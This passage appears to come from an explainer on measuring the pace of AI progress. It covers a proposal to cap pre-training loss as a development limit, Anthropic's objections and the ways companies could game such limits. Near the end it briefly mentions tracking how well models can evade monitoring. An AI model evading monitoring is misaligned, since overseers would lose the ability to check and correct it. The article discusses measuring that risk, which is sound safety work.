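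The extra detail in a capability profile may not be worth including in a forecast of overall progress. Zhu's three factors predicted only slightly better than a plain average, and a forecaster would have to extrapolate three trends instead of one. Profiles are more useful for choosing a model or judging which kind of work AI is likely to take over next.

### Training loss as a speed limit

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss using such numbers to set limits on their own development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that requires no benchmarks. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model that has been through only that first stage of training predicts the next token in text it has not seen:

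$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is $e^L$, so log-perplexity is another name for loss. A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, regardless of how the model later uses it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits using perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

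OpenAI supported the proposal by publishing the loss of 13 models, measured on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster.

This acceleration is far larger than the 1.9-fold one METR found on Anthropic's index. The two figures concern different companies and periods, but they could differ even for a single model, because equal falls in loss need not bring equal gains in the index. Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up can therefore depend heavily on which measure is used.

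Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve and reasons not to rely on it alone. He wrote that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training but doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the examples in the table.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
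| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal losses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. So even if finished models differed along only one dimension, a forecaster would need at least two numbers to describe how developers moved them along it.

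Kaplan also objects that a company could change its loss by altering the training set-up or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Pachocki had acknowledged some of the problems himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the four challenges in his article:

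- comparing different companies' figures is difficult
- loss does not correspond to any practical test of what a model can do
- it misses progress outside pre-training
- nobody knows how low it can go

The first of these depends partly on how models divide text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into three. The first model's average loss is 1.39 per token and the second's is 0.92, although they predicted the word equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

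Larsen and colleagues worry more about deliberate cheating. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and no limit would apply to it. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones might not be. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while they waited at a limit and then advance very quickly once it was lifted. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one part of a wider system, since even a temporary delay gives people more time.

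An index of benchmark scores would answer Kaplan's main objection, because it measures the finished model and so includes the gains from reinforcement learning. But it brings back the problems of choosing benchmarks and running out of hard ones, and different versions of the index may not match. The notes *Epoch AI* describe Anthropic's index as a modified copy of the ECI that covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. They warn against comparing its scores directly with Epoch AI's. On the models that Kaplan cites, the two indices differ by at most about 3 points, but those are older models with many public results, and newer ones could differ more.

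An average is also a questionable basis for a safety limit, because one strong skill can be enough to make a model dangerous. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had a general index of 169 and a cybersecurity index of 171. That gap is small, but a limit on the general index would not prevent a larger one, and a company could stay under the limit by neglecting harmless abilities.

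According to oaoage, Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability together with how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These additional figures measure risks and resources that a general capability score would leave out even if it predicted every benchmark perfectly.
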